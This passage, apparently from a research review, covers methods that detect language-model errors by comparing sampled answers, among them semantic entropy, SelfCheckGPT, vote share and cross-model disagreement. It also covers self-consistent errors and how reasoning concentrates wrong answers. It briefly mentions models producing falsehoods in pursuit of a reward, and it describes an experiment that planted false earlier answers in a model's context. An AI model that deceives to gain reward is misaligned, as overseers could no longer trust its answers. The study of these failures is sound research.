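| Find sentences with false information | 73.0 | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| Find accurate sentences | 27.0 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| Find complete inventions in passages that are not wholly invented | 29.7 | 38.9 | 53.2 |

SelfCheckGPT performed best in every comparison, but the last row is the most informative. In a passage that GPT-3 invented entirely, nearly every sentence is an error, so there are few correct sentences to tell apart from the errors. An observer more often has to find invented claims in a partly true passage, and the method was much less precise at that.

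Manakul and colleagues then replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score barely changed on the first task, from 93.4 to 93.6, but rose from 53.2 to 65.3 on the last. So even a short piece of outside evidence exposed made-up claims that the model's own samples did not. Token probabilities from another model worked less well than GPT-3's own. On the first task, LLaMA-30B's scored 80.9 at best, compared with 87.5 for GPT-3's.

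### Semantic entropy on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available models, with about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The models answered TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, but for CoQA they could read a passage that contained the answer. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for the largest OPT model tested. It did better than three other measures: the plain entropy of the texts, a measure of word overlap between the answers, and P(True). P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it reads several of its own answers and then judges whether a proposed answer is true.

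Much of the signal came from the number of different answers. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. When the model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten answers had 3.9 meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right. On CoQA the averages were only 1.8 and 1.3. CoQA supplies a passage with each question, and a model that has a relevant text to read may vary its answers little even when it is wrong. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the result is a reason for caution about agents, which also answer with relevant text in view.

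OATML published a larger test in *Nature* in 2024. It used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of 400 test questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, biomedicine, Google searches and simple arithmetic. The models answered in a sentence. Some questions came with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The researchers again drew ten answers per question. The AUROC values below are averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

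| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy of the texts | 0.691 |
| Supervised probe | 0.687 |

The supervised probe was a simple classifier that predicted from the model's hidden state whether its answer was right. It needed correctness labels for training, unlike the probes of Kossen and colleagues, which learn to predict semantic entropy. The supervised probe did worse still when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy needs no training, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so OATML expected it might become more competitive in larger models.

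OATML separately tested the methods on the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies described earlier. One comparison method asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, which is close to verbalized confidence, the confidence level a model states when asked. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than this method and than a version of P(True) adapted to long texts. However, after each method discarded the fifth of the claims it rated most doubtful, the claims kept by P(True) were slightly more accurate than those kept by semantic entropy. The test covered only 150 claims about 21 people, so a narrow difference in either direction means little.

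### What the *Nature* study claimed

OATML tries to detect only confabulations, a narrower category than the hallucinations named in the study's title. Confabulations are arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample. In the study's example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

OATML explicitly exclude errors a model learned from false training data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic reasoning failures. Such mistakes can recur in every sample, so OATML say the method does not guarantee factual answers.

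However, the experiments graded answers only as right or wrong, so the average of 0.79 covers all errors, not just confabulations. OATML read it as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, which is reasonable because errors the model repeats lower the figure. They also inferred that confabulations are a major part of all errors, because the supervised probe did worse even though it could in principle learn to recognise any kind of error. But the probe may have done worse because it was trained on only 400 questions in each set.

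An AUROC also does not show how many errors the method cannot detect. Suppose that every right answer has zero entropy, that 58% of the errors vary between samples, and that the other 42% are the same in every sample. The method ranks every varying error correctly and ties the rest with the right answers, so its AUROC is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. This equals OATML's average, even though the method could not distinguish 42% of the errors from right answers. The real proportions may be quite different, because right answers vary too.

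*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) goes further and calls the whole approach a category error. It argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they agree with the facts. This is an accurate description of the calculation, which uses no facts about the world. But agreement can still predict correctness if a model's errors tend to vary, and it did on these questions.

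### Comparisons on newer models

The first experiments used models that are now long out of date. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The tasks were trivia from TriviaQA, mathematics from GSM8K and programming problems from HumanEval. Two methods that compare sampled answers, Deg and EigV, did best overall.

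Both methods start with a similarity score for every pair of answers. Deg is the average dissimilarity, and EigV is a soft count of distinct answers. If the similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the 6-3-1 split from the text game gives a Deg of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54 and an EigV of 3. The leading methods thus use the same information as semantic entropy but summarise it differently.

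The ranking of methods changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores. A threshold tuned on a small model may therefore accept too many wrong answers from a large one.

Training a model as an assistant can also change how the methods rank. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on TriviaQA, each as a base model and as an assistant. For the base models, semantic entropy scored 0.86 on average, compared with 0.76 for token probabilities and 0.71 for a small neural-network probe. For the assistants, semantic entropy fell to 0.78 and the probe rose to 0.77, scoring higher than semantic entropy on Gemma and Qwen. An ensemble that combined the answers of three different models scored 0.85 for the base models and 0.87 for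 the assistants.

These scores give the share of question pairs ranked in the right order, where the order is set by how much probability the model gave to the correct answer rather than by whether its answer was right or wrong, as in an ordinary AUROC. This target probably inflates semantic entropy's score, since the entropy and the target both come from the same distribution of answers. That makes the probe's success on the assistants more striking. The probe still needs training examples and access to hidden states, however, and an ensemble needs several models. For an observer who sees only text, sampling remains the strongest of the methods in these comparisons.

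### How answer length distorts the results

All such comparisons depend on how the answers are graded. Researchers rarely have people check thousands of answers, so they use a program to compare each one with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The score usually combines the share of the reference answer and the share of the model's answer that this sequence covers.

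One of OATML's questions asks which European country has fado as its national music. The reference answer is "Portugal". If a model writes "Fado is the national music of Portugal", the common sequence is "Portugal", which is the whole reference but only one of the seven words in the model's answer. The combined score is 2 × 1 × (1/7) / (1 + 1/7) = 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its score was above 0.3, so this correct sentence would count as wrong, although "Portugal" alone would count as right.

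Many uncertainty methods rate longer answers as more uncertain, because longer texts tend to get lower probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also points out this bias. If the grader wrongly rejects long answers too, the method appears to detect errors when both judgments only reflect length.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of grader affects the evaluation of eight uncertainty methods, using four models and four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. As a control, they used answer length alone as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with real methods under graders that measured word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

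Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the human grades. But the researchers warn that a judge can introduce a shared bias if the same model also helps to compute the uncertainty.

Random grading mistakes do less harm than mistakes that depend on length, which can make the better method score lower than the worse one. Suppose a method's true AUROC is 0.80 and the grader is right about 90% of the answers it accepts and 90% of those it rejects. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, the formula in the paper gives a measured AUROC of 0.74. A second method with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both figures move towards 0.5, but the better method stays ahead.

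This weakens the 2023 results somewhat more than the 2024 ones. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy held up under two other grading rules, but those rules also compared words. For the 2024 results, OATML checked its automatic grades against human ones.

### Questions with several right answers

A question such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. A model that knows all three may spread its samples evenly among them. Its semantic entropy is then about 1.1 nats, higher than in the 6-3-1 example, even though every answer is correct.

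Tomov and colleagues built two sets of such questions, with 468 and 2,553 items, from the existing collections MAQA and AmbigQA. For each question they estimated how a well-informed model should divide its answers by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's key words. For the fire triangle the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They then measured a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this reference distribution, *p*\*, and the model's distribution of answers, *p*, which is Σ *p*\* ln(*p*\*/*p*). It is 0 if the two distributions match, and it grows as the model gives too little probability to right answers.

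The table shows the average scores over the six models, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | TriviaQA | Questions from AmbigQA | Questions from MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

No method did much better than chance on the MAQA questions. On the most ambiguous items, several scores showed the opposite of what they should show, with a wider spread of answers accompanying a smaller error.

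Tomov and colleagues also proved that no formula based only on the model's distribution of answers can avoid the problem. When only one answer is right, the error reduces to −ln *p*(right answer). If the samples divide 6-3-1, no answer has a probability above 0.6, so the error is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51. High entropy therefore guarantees some error. All ten samples could still agree on a wrong answer, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, but this will seldom happen in a model that is accurate on average. Both arguments fail when several answers may be right. The same 6-3-1 split has an error of 0 if the right answers divide in those proportions, and an error of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if only the rarest answer is right.

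The measure of error is so strict that a model that always answers "heat" gets a very large error for omitting fuel and oxygen, although its answer is correct. Someone who only wants an acceptable answer would not count that as a failure, so the near-chance scores overstate the practical harm. The reference distribution is also uncertain, because nobody has shown that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in Wikipedia.

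But an earlier test that used ordinary AUROC also found a decline. In *MAQA* (2024), the source of the smaller set, AUROC was lower on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. The drop was much larger on MAQA's own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, where most questions call for a single answer even if their wording is ambiguous.

The wording of a question can create the same problem in the text game. For an agent that has not yet looked, "Where could the key be?" has several right answers, while "Where is the key?" has only one.

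### Conditions that the tests share

These tests reflect the single-question setting for which researchers developed the methods. They share five conditions.

- The model receives one question, and its answer to that question is all that matters. It does not have to act on the answer or live with the consequences.
- The truth is fixed. The national music of Portugal does not change while the model is answering, and no action by the model could change it.
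- The answer is short, usually a phrase or a sentence. The biographies are the main exception, and there the researchers scored single sentences or claims.
- Someone has a correctness label, in the form of a reference answer or a human judgement. Tomov and colleagues replaced it with a reference distribution, which they had to estimate.
- No new evidence arrives after the question. Some models could read a passage first, as in CoQA, but none received an observation that contradicted what it had already said.

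## Why do models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer?

Suppose the red key is on the shelf, but the agent answers "drawer" in all ten samples. The vote share is 1.0, and the SelfCheckGPT score and the semantic entropy are both 0, so the answer counts as safe under all three methods. The scores would be the same if the key were in the drawer, because they measure how much the answers vary rather than whether they are correct. This is why OATML limited their claims to arbitrary errors.

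When a model favours a wrong answer, taking more samples does not help, because they only give a better estimate of the same distribution. For example, if the correct answer is "shelf" but the model answers "drawer" with probability 0.6 and "shelf" with probability 0.4, a single sample is wrong 60% of the time. The majority answer is wrong 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% with 101.

### Errors that survive every sample

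Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it in every sample. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and used the entailment test of Kuhn and colleagues to check whether all 16 meant the same thing. If they didn't, a wrong answer counted as a varying error.

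They then tested several detection methods on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a collection of science questions. For each model they built two test sets, each with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other all varied. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
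| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which show no variation. Scores can fall below chance because an error with zero entropy ties with every correct answer that also has zero entropy and ranks as more certain than every correct answer that varies. If 8% of the correct answers vary, the AUROC for such errors is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46.

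The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, so they could in principle have caught these errors. They too were all worse at distinguishing repeated errors from correct answers, even the probe that reads the model's hidden state and was trained on labelled examples.

Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the largest with more than 70 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models, so comparing sampled answers misses a larger share of those mistakes.

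The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a single token decides between two answers, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, that probability rises to 0.95, and 15 samples will all be wrong about half the time. At temperature 1, ten samples would include at least one right answer 86% of the time. Some self-consistent errors therefore reflect only a strong preference for the wrong answer, which sampling at a higher temperature would reveal.

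### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many current models reason at length before they answer. Comparing them with models that answer directly reveals little about the effect of reasoning, because the models usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The study drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, for a total of 74,944 samples. Half came from two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, and the rest came from four other models.

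To measure how alike the wrong answers to a problem are, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

C = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers.

Suppose the key is on the shelf and eight samples give "shelf" twice, "drawer" four times, "table" once and "floor" once. Six answers are wrong, so the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and "drawer" wins the vote. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the index would have been 0 and "shelf" would have won with two votes. If all six had been "drawer", the index would have been 1.

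The table shows the average index for each size of Qwen3. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions from many subjects with up to ten options.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
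| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Several differences are imprecise, and four of the ten 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the main evidence for an increase is the consistent direction of the differences.

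Another possible explanation is that the two modes fail on different problems. The index can only be calculated for problems with at least two wrong answers, and models make fewer mistakes when they reason. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 had 117 such problems without reasoning and only 25 with it, and those 25 may be unusually misleading. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten pairs had enough of these problems, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.12.

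Despite this, voting is still useful for models that reason, because reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the vote is in doubt. If more than half of the samples are right, the right answer wins regardless of how the wrong answers are split. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, including some with no correct samples. With reasoning on, their average share fell from 37% to 14%, a factor of 2.7. The reduction was 1.4-fold for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond and 6.5-fold for the larger one on AMC.

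The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Voting among eight samples instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, both in the four models that reasoned and in the four that did not. Agreement among samples also kept most of its ability to detect errors when models reasoned. On the other four benchmarks combined, turning reasoning on lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. Anyone sampling a reasoning model should expect fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will look certain.

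Giving more weight to confident samples did not recover the correct answers that voting missed. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found similar results with PaLM.

### How often high agreement is wrong

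*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested vote share as a confidence score. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, now long superseded, with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, vote share always correlated with whether the majority answer was right, but only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

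The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was not more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, its vote share reached at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.8 in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was also slightly higher. In a separate comparison, prompting the mini model to reason step by step lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. This fits Althoubi's results, because reasoning can make errors more similar but also less frequent, so an answer with high agreement can still become more reliable.

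The 48% figure warrants some caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mini model's, with an average vote share of 0.89 against 0.82, but both models got 48% of the questions right. A few GPQA items also seem to have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, so some "confident errors" may be correct.

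The figure also reflects how hard the questions were. A model that gets half of a test wrong has many more opportunities to be confidently wrong than one that gets a tenth wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were across the versions. The models were wrong in 8.7% of the 23,170 observations. The counts in the paper give an error rate of 5.8% when consistency was at least 0.8 and 34% when it was lower.

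Inconsistency was a good warning sign in that test, but someone who double-checked only the inconsistent answers would have missed 60% of the errors, because nearly 90% of all answers were consistent. The observations are not independent, since each question appears once for every kind of alteration, but that does not change the point about proportions.

### One favourite wrong answer

Wrong samples may agree because the model consistently favours one wrong answer to the question. They may also agree more than this preference alone would explain, if something specific to one batch of samples, such as its prompt, makes them more alike. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources of agreement in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

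They used questions for which they had several batches of samples. For each batch whose majority answer was wrong, they used only the other batches to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated new batches by drawing every answer independently with those probabilities, and kept the batches whose majority was also wrong. They divided the average vote share in these simulated batches by the average in the real wrong batches to get the fraction of the agreement that a fixed preference can reproduce.

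On Ding's data, the fixed preference reproduced 81–93% of the agreement for GPQA Diamond and 59–78% for AIME. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also collected their own data from five openly available Qwen and Gemma models, using one fixed prompt and four batches of 32 samples per question. On that data, the fixed preference reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks, with estimates from 100% to 106%. They used simulations to trace the excess over 100% to the small number of batches behind each estimate.

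The gap in Ding's data may come from the prompts. Suppose half of the participants' prompts lead a model to answer "drawer" every time and the other half "table", when the key is actually on the shelf. Every batch then has a vote share of 1.0, but ten independent draws from the pooled even split would have an average vote share of only 0.62. The calculation would leave 38% of the agreement unexplained, even though the samples within each batch were independent. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed the preference to vary between batches, this more than accounted for the gap on AIME. The GPT-4.1 and open-model data differ in both the models used and how the data were collected, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

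The open-model result is the relevant one for anyone sampling a single model with a single prompt. The wrong samples agree because each is drawn independently from the same distribution, in which the most likely answer is wrong.

### Possible causes

It is still unclear why a model's answers sometimes cluster around a wrong one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training on example answers, and say that controlled experiments are needed to find out. Repetition across many documents would raise a model's confidence in a falsehood just as it would in a truth.

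Some repeated errors seem to reflect a convention more than a false belief. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models all gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of these were grading mistakes. In one of the real errors, all four models reported an energy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kJ per gram. The models had followed the usual practice of reporting such energies per mole, and a model that follows this practice will give the same answer each time it is asked.

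On multiple-choice questions, a model may repeat an answer partly because it favors or avoids certain option letters. Ding drew 50 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order, then repeated this with two random orders. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The majority answer kept the same content in all the orders on only 35% of questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. The sample is small and the confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, but much of the agreement evidently depended on the order of the options.

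Shuffling the options between samples is a simple remedy for a model's habit of favouring certain letters, but it exposes only some errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova still found consistent wrong answers after reordering and relabelling the options. Letter habits also cannot explain errors on questions without options, like those of Tan and colleagues. They do not easily explain Althoubi's multiple-choice results either, since the weights, the questions and the order of the options were the same with reasoning on and off.

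Training may also narrow the range of answers. Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy works less well on models with assistant training than on their base versions, and Ding suggests that such training concentrates probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. Althoubi cites an experiment by Saha and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could verify reduced the variety of ways a model continued its reasoning. That experiment examined only reasoning that led to correct answers, so it does not show directly that the training makes wrong answers more alike.

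Althoubi's experiment suggests that training is not the whole explanation, because the errors became more concentrated when the model reasoned, even though the weights were the same in both modes. One proposal is that a line of reasoning commits the model to an answer well before it writes the answer down. This would explain why the final tokens look confident, but not why eight separate lines of reasoning, each of which could have led to a different answer, reach the same wrong one.

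### Asking a different model

When a model's samples share its mistakes, consulting another model may help. Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors are often specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

In a cross-model probe, one model answers the question, and a second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. A small classifier predicts from the verifier's hidden state whether the answer is wrong. The method then takes a weighted average of this prediction and one from an ordinary probe on the first model. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87, and from 0.73 to 0.83 when the classifiers were trained on TriviaQA instead.

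Even small verifiers helped a little. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, the ordinary probe scored 0.83. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.85, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.88. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's hidden state. The method might therefore also work on answers from a commercial model, provided that the verifier is open. It needs labelled examples for training.

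*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, then subtracts this from how much they differ from other models' answers. The result is the extra disagreement that appears only between models. For example, suppose the agent says "drawer" every time, while the other models say "drawer" half the time and "shelf" half the time. If answers count as either identical or completely different, the disagreement is 0 within the model and 0.5 between models, so the extra disagreement is 0.5.

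Using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. Averaged over the models, using all five gave a higher AUROC on all ten tasks, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within the model, where a model's own samples can't be used to flag errors, wrong answers still showed clearly more disagreement between models than right ones.

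The gain was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several acceptable answers. They also warn that models with similar training data may give the same wrong answers. Such shared misconceptions would also make the gain smaller.

A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the tokens of the first model's answer are under the second model. This needs no labels, and it works best when the first model is confidently wrong and the second assigns low probability to the specific wrong words. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that two larger models identified Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

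### Do different models share their confident errors?

Other audits have found that different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

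Ding found that different models also tend to share the wrong answers they repeat. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (67%), compared with the 31% expected from each model's general preference for certain letters. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10 of 14) and weaker for Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12). These numbers are small, but the models mostly gave the shared wrong answers with high vote shares. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova counted 159 consistent errors shared by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 45 expected if the models failed independently. That baseline ignores differences in question difficulty, which alone would make the models fail together more often.

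Much of the apparent conflict with Tan and colleagues comes from using different denominators. Their 9.6% is a share of all the errors that the first model repeats, including those on questions that the second model gets right. The 60% of Kim and colleagues covers only questions that both models get wrong. If the second model is wrong on 16% of the questions where the first repeats an error, and chooses the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the overlap is 0.16 × 0.6 = 9.6%, and both figures are correct. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which makes the overlap smaller.

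Models are also more likely to share a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, which often have one wrong option that attracts every model, than on free-text questions, which can be answered wrongly in many ways. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this effect in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. After this correction, the two models still shared errors more often than chance would predict, but the excess was modest, and it was larger for more similar models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it was 0.17 for pairs whose ordinary writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs.

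The choice of models probably explains part of the remaining difference. Tan and colleagues paired open models from 2024, while Ding and Zhang, Gondara and Novikova paired leading commercial ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a leading model and an open one. A weaker open model may therefore provide more independent evidence about a leading model's answer than a leading model from another company would, although it will also raise more false alarms.

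Different models seem to share wrong answers most often on difficult specialist questions. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on hard medical cases, and a majority of them chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

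Disagreement among models can warn of an error even when the majority vote is wrong. The vote was wrong on 15.7% of the legal questions, but all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6%, so at least one model gave the right answer in about nine in ten of the vote's errors. Models must also have disagreed on many questions that the majority got right. Disagreement from another model is a good reason to recheck an agent's answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, particularly when the two models are similar or the question has an obvious wrong answer.

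## What changes when the belief is about an environment?

The repeated errors described so far occur because the model's training or reasoning favours a wrong answer. An agent in the text game can also be wrong for reasons outside the model. Its history may contain a mistake, or the key may have moved since the agent last saw it. These possibilities change what agreement and disagreement among samples indicate.

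### Ten samples, one history

Suppose the agent misreads a room description and writes in its notes that the red key is on the shelf, when it is really in the drawer. If an observer then samples ten answers from the same fixed history, the false note is in the model's context every time. Resampling can correct an error the model makes while answering, but not one already in the history.

If each of 11 samples independently had a 20% chance of misreading the description, the majority would be wrong about 1% of the time. If the agent instead had a 20% chance of misreading it once, before the observer froze the history, and every sample repeated that reading, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time. The vote share would be 1.0 whether that reading was right or wrong.

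The agent may have been unsure of its mistaken belief when it wrote it down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a near tie and a firm conviction can lead to the same note or tool call, so later steps receive the decision without the uncertainty behind it. An agent whose ten sampled answers about the key's location would have split 6-3-1 may write "The key is in the drawer" and then give that location all ten times. Its semantic entropy falls from 0.90 nats to 0, although it has learned nothing new about the key. In their experiments, passing on a signal of the original uncertainty reduced overconfidence at the next step in every model tested.

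In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly earlier answers influence later ones. They sampled 50 answers to each of 50 GPQA Diamond questions. In some conditions, the conversation already contained two, five or ten turns in which the model seemed to have given the same wrong answer, which the researchers had picked at random. The table shows the average entropy of the answers in bits, where an even spread over the four options gives 2.

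| Model | No planted answers | 2 turns | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The answers converged, largely on the planted mistake. Of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, 70% repeated the planted option after two turns and 99% after ten. Because the planted options were chosen at random, this can't simply reflect errors the model already favoured. But ten identical turns are cruder than most agents' histories, and two turns barely affected the Llama model.

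False text from outside the model is closer to a false observation. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) had three models answer each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct passage, or with one that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include plausible errors. Without a passage, the share of correct answers varied widely between questions. It clustered near 1 with correct passages and near 0 with false ones. Wrong answers can differ from one another, but the models' token scores indicated little uncertainty on questions where a false passage had changed the answers from mostly right to mostly wrong.

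Changing the history a model sees can help where drawing more samples does not. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model's past errors led to further errors in a long series of simple steps. Keeping only the most recent turns improved performance significantly, while majority voting with Gemma 3 12B improved it only slightly. An agent in the text game can't drop its history so freely, because it would lose the record of where it saw the key.

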